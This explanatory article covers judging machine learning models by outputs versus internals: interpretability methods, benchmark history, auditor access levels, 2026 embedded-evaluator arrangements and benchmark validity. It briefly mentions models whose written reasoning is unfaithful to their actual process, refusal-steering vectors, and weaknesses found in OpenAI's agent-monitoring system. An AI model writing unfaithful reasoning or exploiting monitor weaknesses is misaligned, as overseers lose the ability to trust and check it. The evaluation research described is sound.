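# Judging machine learning models by inputs and outputs, and what is lost by ignoring their internals

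## What it means to judge a model by its inputs and outputs

Input-output evaluation means judging a machine learning model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. An evaluator collects questions, images or other test items, runs the model on them, and compares the results with reference answers or a standard of acceptable behaviour. Researchers also call this behavioural or black-box evaluation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes it as the default way of assessing deep learning systems. The alternative is to examine the computation between input and output, which in a modern network means studying billions of numbers that no person chose. Researchers disagree about how much that examination adds, especially when a model's failure could be dangerous.

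### A model as a function

A trained model is a mathematical function, f_θ: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs, Y is the set of possible outputs, and θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For an image classifier, X contains images and Y contains labels. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software builds an answer by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the text and running the model again.

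Barez and colleagues define the behavioural study of a model as the study of pairs (x, f_θ(x)), where x comes from a finite test set D inside X. If each test input x_i has a reference answer y_i, the simplest score is accuracy, which is the share of test inputs for which f_θ(x_i) = y_i and so depends on the model only through its outputs.

A toy example shows what judging a model by its inputs and outputs leaves out. Two programs are supposed to add two whole numbers between 0 and 99. There are 10,000 possible inputs, and the test set contains four of them. Program A adds digit by digit and carries. Program B stores the answers for four pairs and returns 0 for every other pair.

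| Input | Correct sum | Program A (adds) | Program B (looks up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 5 (tested) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 20, 31 (tested) | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 46, 38 (tested) | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 9, 90 (tested) | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 5, 7 (not tested) | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Both programs score 100%. Testing one more item, the first pair in reverse order, would tell them apart, and so would reading the source code. If program B's list held all 10,000 sums, no permitted input could tell them apart, even though one program would still be adding and the other looking up answers. Philosophers of science call this situation underdetermination. The difference matters to someone who plans to extend the program to three-digit numbers, but not to someone who only wants sums in the original range.

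### Internals, and what researchers do with them

A model's internals are its weights and its activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next once training ends. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input, and it changes with every input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token starts as a vector h_0, and every layer adds two updates to it:

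h'_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h'_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h'_ℓ)

The attention step (Attn) mostly moves information between token positions. The second step, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. These equations leave out a rescaling step. Most of the methods below work on the vector h at a chosen layer and position.

These numbers are harder to understand than the source code of program A. Engineers specify how the network learns, but the resulting weights have no comments or variable names, and a single entry of h often responds to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader. Researchers have therefore built tools to find out what the vectors contain.

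A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts one property of the input from an activation. It usually has the form p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w is a learned vector, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. To build a probe for negation, a researcher runs many labelled sentences through the model, saves h for each one, and fits w and b to the labels. The model does not change. The researcher has to name the property in advance, and a complex probe may compute the property from other information in h instead of finding it there. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations.

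*Steering* adds a vector v to an activation h and lets the computation continue with the result, h' = h + αv. A common choice for v is the average activation on inputs that have some trait minus the average on inputs that lack it, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Researchers have found vectors that push a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Such a vector may capture only part of how the model represents refusal.

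*Ablation* removes something and observes what happens. The crudest version sets an activation to zero. A finer one deletes only the part of h that lies along a probe's direction:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

After this step w·h̃ is zero, so the probe returns the same probability for every input. If the model then does worse at its task, the deleted information probably mattered, though imperfect deletion can also damage other information. If the model does just as well, it may not have used the information, or it may store another copy elsewhere.

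Activation patching is a similar method in which the researcher replaces an activation instead of deleting it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of taking activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" and inserting them while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the output changes from Paris to Rome, the inserted activations carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment gives no information about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

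A *sparse autoencoder* does not require the researcher to name a property first. It rests on the hypothesis that a network packs more features into h than h has entries, with each feature a direction and only a few active at a time. The autoencoder is a separate, small network. Its encoder E turns h into a long list z = E(h) that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder D rebuilds h from the list. In the standard version, training minimises

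‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in the list, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts on which each feature is most active and give it a label, which remains a guess until someone tests it. The rebuilt activation also loses something. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues describe, researchers replaced activations in GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, with reconstructions from an autoencoder of 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. (A newer device, the natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a text description instead of a list.)

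A *circuit* is the part of a network's computation that accounts for a particular behaviour. It is described as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges show how information flows between them. In a well-known example, two attention heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, so that if a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, "Lovelace" becomes more likely after the next "Ada". To find a circuit, researchers choose a task and a dataset, patch components to see which ones affect the result, and then propose and test a role for each. They then check whether the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, whether any of its nodes are unnecessary, and whether they have left out a node that matters. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match the whole model closely on average over a dataset but poorly on individual items.

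### Reading an activation and changing it

These methods support claims of different strength. A probe can find information that the program never uses. Suppose program A also stored whether the sum is even in a variable that no later line uses. A probe on that variable would predict evenness perfectly, but deleting the variable would change no output. Because probes find correlations, Sharkey and colleagues advise using them to generate hypotheses about causes, then confirming those hypotheses by intervention. Steering, ablation and patching are interventions. Barez and colleagues reserve the name mechanistic interpretability for work that engages with internals and makes causal claims by changing them, so a probe alone does not qualify.

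Neuroscientists also distinguish correlation from causation. A brain scan shows which patterns of activity accompany a task, and switching chosen neurons on or off with light shows which of them produce the behaviour. Even a successful intervention does not reveal the mechanism, meaning the internal steps by which a model turns an input into an output. If pushing h along v makes a model refuse, then v can influence refusal, but this does not show how the model ordinarily comes to refuse. Some purposes don't require causal evidence. A correlation may be enough for an alarm, which needs only a signal that reliably accompanies the danger.

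### What the evaluator has permission to see

The choice of method often depends on what the developer allows. Black-box access is permission only to query a model and see its outputs. This is enough to run a test set or to write prompts by hand that try to provoke a bad answer. White-box access is permission to read and alter the weights and activations, and all the methods described above require it or something close to it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) count the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further, as part of white-box access. They also describe intermediate, grey-box arrangements. For example, a developer might reveal the probabilities behind each token, or let an auditor run any procedure on the model through an interface that prevents copying of the weights.

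Casper and colleagues treat access to training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results as a separate category, which they call outside-the-box access. Auditors can use it to answer questions that are hard to answer from queries or activations. For example, a record showing that someone had copied program B's list from the test set would settle that case without further testing. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have more than black-box access, but their categories are useful even to readers who disagree. They also report that, at the time, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation.

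The chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, is an output, although it can look like a view of the model's internals. The model generates it token by token, just as it generates the answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain of thought affects what follows. Anyone to whom the developer shows it can read it with black-box access, without seeing any weights or activations. Sharkey and colleagues grant that reading it resembles interpretability in its aim, since it tries to explain a decision, but they cite several studies in which the written reasoning was not entirely faithful to the process behind the answer. Program B, for example, could print "write 2, carry 1" beside its stored 12, which would be correct arithmetic even though the program never calculated the sum.

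### Ranking a model and finding out its strategy

Researchers can use a model's outputs to compare it with other models or to test hypotheses about how it works. For comparison they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The items are often tasks that people find hard, and the score is the proportion that a model solves. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts benchmarks with the experiments of cognitive science, which has spent some 70 years inferring mental processes largely from behaviour. Such an experiment starts from a hypothesis about how a system works and uses items on which the hypothesis predicts a particular pattern of success and error.

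McCoy and co-workers expected language models to do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where commonness should make no difference, because the models learn mainly by predicting the next token. When they asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, its accuracy was 97% when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. When it had to decode a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% for messages that were likely sentences and 13% for unlikely strings of words. An ordinary counting benchmark would have averaged the two counting results and hidden the pattern. GPT-4 is an old model, but the same test design works on newer ones.

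Models that take images as well as text provide another example. They easily found a target with one distinctive feature, but when only a combination of features marked the target, they did worse as distractors multiplied. People show the same pattern, and Ku and colleagues take it as a sign that the models process many items at once and that the items interfere with one another. Some other process might produce the same errors, but this is still an inference about internal processing drawn from black-box evidence alone. The untested pair in the table above could support the same kind of inference, since reversing 7 and 5 should make no difference to a program that adds.

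Cognitive scientists often sort such evidence using three levels that David Marr set out in his book *Vision* (1982). He illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The level of *computation* covers what the machine does and why. The register adds because only addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, for example that the order of the goods doesn't change the total. The level of *algorithm* covers how the machine represents numbers and the procedure it uses to combine them, perhaps decimal digits and carrying. The level of *implementation* covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child adding with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register on quite different hardware. The number of levels is partly a matter of convenience. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, an earlier working paper by Marr, listed four.

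A benchmark score is mainly evidence about the level of computation. It is evidence that the model computes the intended function, at least on the tested items. The version of program B with 10,000 stored sums would get a perfect score on every possible input, because even that score would show only what a program computes. Behaviour can also provide evidence about the algorithm because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio abandoned their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes largely because of experiments on human perception, but they kept their view of what the brain computes in that task.

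Authors disagree about which level the study of internals belongs to. Ku and colleagues put circuits and sparse autoencoders at the level of implementation and treat artificial neurons as the counterpart of the brain's physical parts. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) puts the same research at the level of representation and algorithm, and uses "implementation" for the physical or software medium that realises them. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) had applied the scheme to the learning process instead, so "algorithm" meant the procedure that trains a network rather than anything the trained network does. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the boundary between algorithm and implementation, since the same numbers serve as both the procedure and the parts. To assess a claim to have found a model's algorithm, readers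 therefore need to know whether it rests on a pattern of errors, a probe, or an intervention.

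## Why machine learning research settled on input-output evaluation

Researchers began ranking systems by their scores on a shared test partly to win back the trust of funders. In 1966 a committee led by John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, told the US government that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. In a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, Pierce compared most speech recognition researchers to mad inventors and untrustworthy engineers. The linguist Mark Liberman, who told this history in his 2015 lecture *Reproducible Research and the Common Task Method*, links Pierce's attacks to a long shortage of American funding for this research.

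### The common task method

In the mid-1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started a new speech recognition programme. Its manager, Charles Wayne, needed results that a sceptic like Pierce could not dismiss as showmanship. Every team therefore worked on the same task with the same data, and a government standards laboratory, now called NIST, did the scoring. The statistician David Donoho describes the general arrangement in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). Competitors receive a public set of examples with correct answers and use it to build a rule for predicting answers. A referee then runs each rule on test examples the competitors have never seen and reports the score automatically.

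For speech, the usual score is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of words in a correct transcript, and S, D and I are the numbers of words the system substituted, deleted and wrongly inserted. A system that gets one word wrong and drops another in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 20%. The formula does not depend on how the system works. A statistical recogniser with little phonetics in it could beat one built from phoneticians' rules, and statistical recognisers came to dominate the field.

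Liberman thinks the method succeeded partly because funders could see progress from one year to the next. Researchers could also compute the score themselves as often as they liked, and keep whatever changes lowered the error. Shared data and a shared measure helped methods spread between groups, and some groups joined without any DARPA money. He recalls complaints that working this way was like being back in first grade, with constant tests and no choice of subject.

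David Aha and fellow graduate students at the University of California, Irvine, started the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1987. It gave shared data to researchers who had no sponsor to organise a competition. Until then, authors had often tested new algorithms on their own data, so readers could not compare results across papers. The repository solved that problem, but the answers were public and authors scored their own algorithms. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) notes that critics were already warning that the repository encouraged papers that pursued marginal gains.

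ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009, was larger than earlier benchmarks, and its annual competition returned to the practice of hiding the test answers from competitors. Competitors trained their systems on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A system made an error if the correct label was not among its five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Many vision researchers had doubted that neural networks could compete with features designed by hand, and the size of the gap made that doubt hard to defend. Biecek and colleagues date the dominance of benchmark scores as a measure of progress to this period.

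Language researchers then had to compare models that could do many tasks. GLUE, released in 2018, averaged results on nine language tasks into one number. Chat models raised a different difficulty, because a request for advice or a poem has no single reference answer. Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, dealt with this by showing visitors replies from two unnamed models and asking which was better. Its organisers turned the votes into a ranking with a model of the form

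P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j))

where β_i is the estimated strength of model i. Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and a lead of one unit gives the stronger model about 73% of the votes. The reference answers have gone, but voters still see only outputs.

### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman gave this way of working its best-known defence in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He pictured nature as a black box that receives inputs x and produces outputs y. Statisticians in what he called the data modelling culture assume a form for the process inside the box, for example

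y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + … + b_kx_k + ε

where ε is random noise. They estimate the coefficients b from data, check how well the equation fits, and then interpret the coefficients as facts about nature. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians worked this way. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process as complex and unknown. They look for any function f(x) that predicts y well, and judge it by its accuracy on data that they did not use to build it.

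Breiman complained that statisticians drew conclusions about nature from equations that might describe it badly. He argued that if a model predicts poorly, its coefficients have little value, even if they are easy to interpret. He accepted that the alternative was harder to interpret. He gave random forests, his own method of combining many decision trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

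Breiman still cared about explanation. In one example he used records of 155 hepatitis patients to predict who would survive. Logistic regression, a standard data model, was wrong for 17.4% of patients in cross-validation, and a random forest for 12.3%. To find out which measurements most affected the forest's predictions, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable among the patients, ran the altered records through the forest, and recorded how much the error rose. The variables that were important by this measure differed from those that were important in the regression. This method studies a model by intervening on its inputs, so Breiman did not need to read the trees.

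Breiman's black box was nature, whereas the present dispute is about the model. The two are connected because an unreadable model can still predict accurately, and so meet a standard based on predictive accuracy. In a published reply to Breiman, the statistician David Cox objected that people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data, such as the effect of a new policy. Held-out data from the old conditions provide much weaker support for such predictions, which may require some understanding of the process that produced the data. Cox's objection also applies to a trained network if its users intend to rely on it under distribution shift, meaning on inputs unlike those in the test.

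### Why the practice persists

Researchers settled on input-output evaluation partly because of cost. Once someone has written the questions and answers, testing another model costs little more than running it, though tests that need human judges or hours of work by the model are more expensive. The same test also works on models of any design. Speech researchers kept using word error rate after they replaced most of their older statistical methods with neural networks. By contrast, researchers have to fit a probe or find a circuit again for each new network. That disadvantage can be overstated, however. Biecek and colleagues point out that the pair of attention heads that continues repeated patterns, studied in GPT-2, is still relevant to understanding GPT-4, while the benchmarks that GPT-2 mastered in 2019 are of little use now.

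People who agree on little besides the test can also use a score to settle an argument, as they did with AlexNet's. Rankings of models often hold up on fresh test data, so this is more than a convention. Authors and reviewers treat a new best score as a result that needs little further defence. Biecek and colleagues argue that this rewards researchers for building the next model over understanding the current one, and that interest in a model drops sharply once another passes it on a leaderboard, even if many people still use it.

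Companies also value the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Meta probably went to that trouble because customers or investors pay attention to the ranking.

Shared tests also get rid of bad ideas. An elegant training method that does not improve accuracy soon loses its supporters. Interpretability research has no agreed measure of whether someone has understood a network, so a plausible but mistaken account of its internals can survive longer. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how this can happen in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated an old computer chip running three video games and studied it with standard methods from neuroscience. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one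 of the games. Engineers know from the chip's design that each transistor does an elementary job unrelated to any particular game, so it would be a mistake to call these the transistors for Donkey Kong.

Interpretability researchers have tried to build a benchmark of their own. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides small transformers trained to contain known circuits, so that others can check whether their methods recover them. But a network forced to use a chosen algorithm may not resemble one that learned freely, and nobody knows the correct circuits for a network that learned freely. A good score on such a benchmark therefore carries less weight than a good score on ImageNet, which directly tested the intended task of labelling photographs.

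### How much of the field works this way

People often say that most machine learning research judges models only by their outputs. The best-known evidence comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 100 highly cited papers line by line. The papers were published in 2008–2009 and 2018–2019 at two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. The analysis identified 59 values that researchers used to justify or praise their own work. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89% and quantitative evidence in 85%. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms.

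The study shows that performance was a nearly universal value among influential papers at two conferences, but not how many papers omitted any analysis of a model's internals. A paper can emphasise performance and still analyse how its model works. Highly cited papers may also not be typical, and the sample ends before most of the current work on the internals of language models.

Bernard Koch and David Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) uses interviews and computational analysis of the research record to explain how the field came to judge models this way. By their account, funders treated AI as a basic science until the late 1980s and let researchers decide what counted as progress. After that approach disappointed them, the US government steered the field towards measurable gains on tasks of military and commercial interest. Koch and Peterson credit benchmarking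 with rapid progress, since newcomers could see at once what to work on and whether they had succeeded, but say it also discouraged exploration beyond ever-larger deep learning models. Their history is good evidence that benchmarking became the field's organising practice, though a history of this kind does not survey every paper.

An earlier study by Koch, Denton and colleagues, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), counted how often datasets were used. In records from the website Papers With Code, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. This shows how concentrated benchmarking had become, but it is little evidence of how many researchers study internals. There seems to be no published count of interpretability's share of machine learning papers. Biecek and colleagues write of thousands of papers on new architectures and training techniques and "far fewer"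 on how any single model works, but they give no figures. "Most" is therefore a reasonable but unmeasured judgement about the field.

### What outside evaluators are allowed to see

Limited access to models helps keep input-output evaluation in use for the most capable systems. A university researcher can read the activations of a model whose weights are public, but can study only the outputs when the developer offers nothing else. Limited access cannot have started the practice, because DARPA's competitions used it decades before today's proprietary models existed.

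Early outside evaluations were limited. Google gave external testers black-box access to a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and let them turn down the safety filters, according to the model's technical report, as quoted in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its staff worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what they found, and lacked the access a proper audit would need.

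By January 2026, external evaluators' access to models had improved only partly. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators were still often restricted to black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought added. Evaluators also had little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

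Casper and colleagues argue for giving auditors more than black-box access. A model has far too many possible inputs to test, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter, and the result depends on those guesses. An auditor limited to outputs also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter placed around it, and someone who stole the weights would get the model without the filter. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers on it without fixing the underlying fault.

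White-box access also makes the search for failures more efficient. Suppose an auditor wants to alter an image with d numbers in it so that a classifier makes a mistake, and L measures how wrong the classifier is. With the weights, one backward pass through the network gives the gradient of L, which is the effect of a tiny change in every one of the d numbers. An auditor who can only query the model, and who sees precise scores, could estimate the same thing by changing one number at a time:

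∂L/∂x_i ≈ (L(x + εe_i) − L(x)) / ε

where e_i picks out the i-th number and ε is small. That takes d + 1 queries, or about 150,000 for a small colour photograph. Cleverer black-box searches need fewer, but they are still working without information that the white-box auditor gets almost for free.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. They start from the constraints of trade secrets, data privacy, and small budgets that auditors and companies face. Auditors can query a system without the company handing over its code or data. The same audit works on different kinds of model and needs no revision when the developer changes the training process, and auditors can run it before release and on hypothetical cases. Cen and Alur also argue that black-box evidence is more conclusive, because a system's answer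 to a query directly shows what the system does, whereas the significance of a line of code or a training record is open to dispute.

One proposal is to treat an audit as a statistical test. The null hypothesis represents a legal presumption, such as that a company complies with the law, and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. Suppose a hiring tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 250 of 1,000 similar applicants from another. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance a little over 1% of the time. A regulator using a 5% threshold would reject the presumption, having accepted in advance that it would wrongly accuse one in twenty compliant companies.

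The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always enough, since it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. The papers differ mainly in the kind of evaluation they have in mind. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, which calls for a cheap procedure that works for every vendor. Cen and Alur conclude that access to the entire learning pipeline is often unnecessary for such audits, because nobody can tailor a large-scale audit to each system. Casper and colleagues have in mind thorough scrutiny of particular systems, including models with dangerous abilities, and they warn that a system can pass a simple test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. Testing outcomes is well suited to a law about selection rates, but it gives much less reason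 for confidence about failures that no one has yet seen.

Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders more access. Charnock and colleagues note that even token probabilities, a grey-box form of access, can let an outsider work out details of a model's size and architecture. They think companies can probably manage such risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and secure rooms, as other industries do.

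The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for adequate access for independent evaluators but does not specify which kind of access is appropriate when. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the code's examples of access, which include activations, gradients and versions of the model with the fewest safety measures. Charnock and colleagues believe that black-box access with minimal information already matches what the code calls "best practice", and that white-box access belongs under its heading for "more innovative" methods.

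### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, argued for slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on their risks could catch up. He wanted each leading company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and the processes that train them. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

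METR already had access to more than model outputs. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks, it received internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. In early 2026, four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for a pilot study that became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). However, a raw chain of thought is still an output, and documents and interviews are outside-the-box evidence.

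On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive the promised access. Under the terms reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover.

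Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information than those in the lowest and have publication rights similar to METR's.

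Employee-like access does not necessarily include white-box access. The terms NDTV reports concern systems, equipment and publication, and do not mention permission to read activations or alter weights. The exclusion of architecture could matter because it is hard to interpret an activation without knowing where in the network it comes from. Anthropic says it is worried about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's team can probably learn a great deal about how Anthropic trains and tests its models, but it is less clear whether the team can run its own experiments on the models' internals.

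The arrangement is also voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. Critics cited in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* compare this to the conflicts of interest in private accounting, although METR takes no funding from AI companies. When that article appeared, OpenAI had not yet presented a plan for embedded evaluators, but it had allowed narrower work. In a three-week exercise, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several, and METR published the results on 22 October.

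## What a benchmark score shows and what it leaves unexplained

A benchmark score is better evidence of how a model compares with other models than of how well it will do on new material. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, argues this in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He points out that rankings of models tend to replicate from one dataset to another, although the scores themselves do not. Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks and thinks that, according to statistical theory, they should have failed because researchers put test sets on the internet instead of locking them away. Yet the field made real progress by competing over the scores.

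### Rankings replicate better than scores

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set to see whether the published results would hold. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave hired labellers the original instructions, and ended up with 10,000 images. Existing classifiers scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking hardly changed, with AlexNet 64th on both sets and the original leader third on the new one.

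To find the cause, they split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S and L_S′ are the error rates on the old and new test sets. L_D and L_D′ are the error rates the model would have on an unlimited supply of images collected in the old and new ways. The brackets measure, in order, how far researchers had adapted the model to the old test images, how much the two collections differ, and the effect of chance, which is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 images. The latest networks lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. If adaptation were the main cause, they should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the same images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the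 easiest candidate images. The reported accuracy therefore depended heavily on how the images were selected.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, made a much bigger change. Their dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, like ImageNet, but they excluded ImageNet's classes and used software to select images from the web by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the labels. They then trained six network designs from scratch, from AlexNet of 2012 to ConvNeXt of 2022. The best reached about 50% accuracy, against about 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order and their gains over AlexNet were proportionally similar. Salaudeen and Hardt fixed the adjustable settings and the number of training runs in advance so that they couldn't keep adjusting a network until it reached its expected rank. As a result, some designs may not have reached their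 best performance.

They also give a simple reason for caring more about how a benchmark ranks models than about their accuracy scores. If someone replaces a fifth of the benchmark's answer key with random labels, a model that used to score 85% will score about 68%, and one that scored 75% will score about 60%. Both scores drop, but the same model still ranks first.

Model rankings on one dataset do not always carry over to others. Researchers tested ImageNet networks on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as sorting photographs from wildlife cameras, and on several of them higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results. Hardt also expects rankings to be less stable on language model benchmarks that combine many tasks. Suppose a benchmark averages each model's rank over three tasks, and model B leads because it beats model A on two of them. Two weaker models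 then enter, finishing between A and B on the third task and behind both on the others. B's average rank worsens from 1.33 to 2 while A's stays at 1.67, so A takes the lead although neither model has changed.

A good benchmark can often support the claim that one model is better than another at the kind of task it tests, but the claim that a model has a particular ability needs more evidence.

### From a score to an ability

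Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat benchmarks as measuring instruments, like school exams or intelligence tests. They write the step from a measurement to a conclusion as

M ∧ A → I

where M is the set of scores, I is the inference someone wants to draw, and A is the set of assumptions that make the inference valid. For the claim that a model has an ability and will show it in use, the assumptions amount to roughly these:

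1. The test items represent the ability.
2. The model did not see the items in training.
3. The scoring is right.
4. The result carries over to the conditions of use.

An inference from a benchmark score has several steps, and the failure of one can invalidate the inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the image of a bridge with several spans to describe this. Rankings are safer because a fault that affects all models equally doesn't change their order.

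Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, which nobody can measure directly, and nobody can directly measure "reasoning" in a language model either. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) distinguishes several checks. One is whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability. A reasoning benchmark made up entirely of arithmetic puzzles would fail this check. Another is whether scores correlate with those on tests of similar abilities, and only with those.

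The second check lends itself to statistics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the example of four mathematics benchmarks: MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench. If all four measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. In its simplest standard form, a latent factor model expresses this as

x_ij = λ_j f_i + ε_ij

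Here x_ij is the standardised score of model i on benchmark j, f_i is the model's unobserved ability, λ_j is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and ε_ij is everything else. If the ε terms are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their λ values, so benchmarks with values of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. The mathematics benchmarks should also correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of other skills, such as translation. This condition may be hard to meet if larger models are better at nearly everything. A strong correlation also does not identify the shared factor. Scores on four mathematics benchmarks could correlate because familiarity with the same published exam problems raises all of them.

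The premise about training data is hard to check because language models are trained on enormous collections of web text, and outsiders usually don't know what those contain. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on evaluation published between 1981 and 2024 and list contamination, the leak of test items into training data, among 22 recurring concerns. One detection method they cite compares the probability a model assigns to the test items in their published order with the probability it assigns to a random shuffle. A model that wasn't trained on the test file should not favor the published order, so if it assigns that order a clearly higher probability, it was probably trained on the file. The check requires token probabilities, and it may miss a model that was trained on reworded questions or on the questions one at a time.

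Even if the test questions have not leaked, a model may have been trained on very similar ones. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who prepared better for the exam. His remedy, described in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, is to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it is not possible with proprietary models that the evaluator cannot fine-tune.

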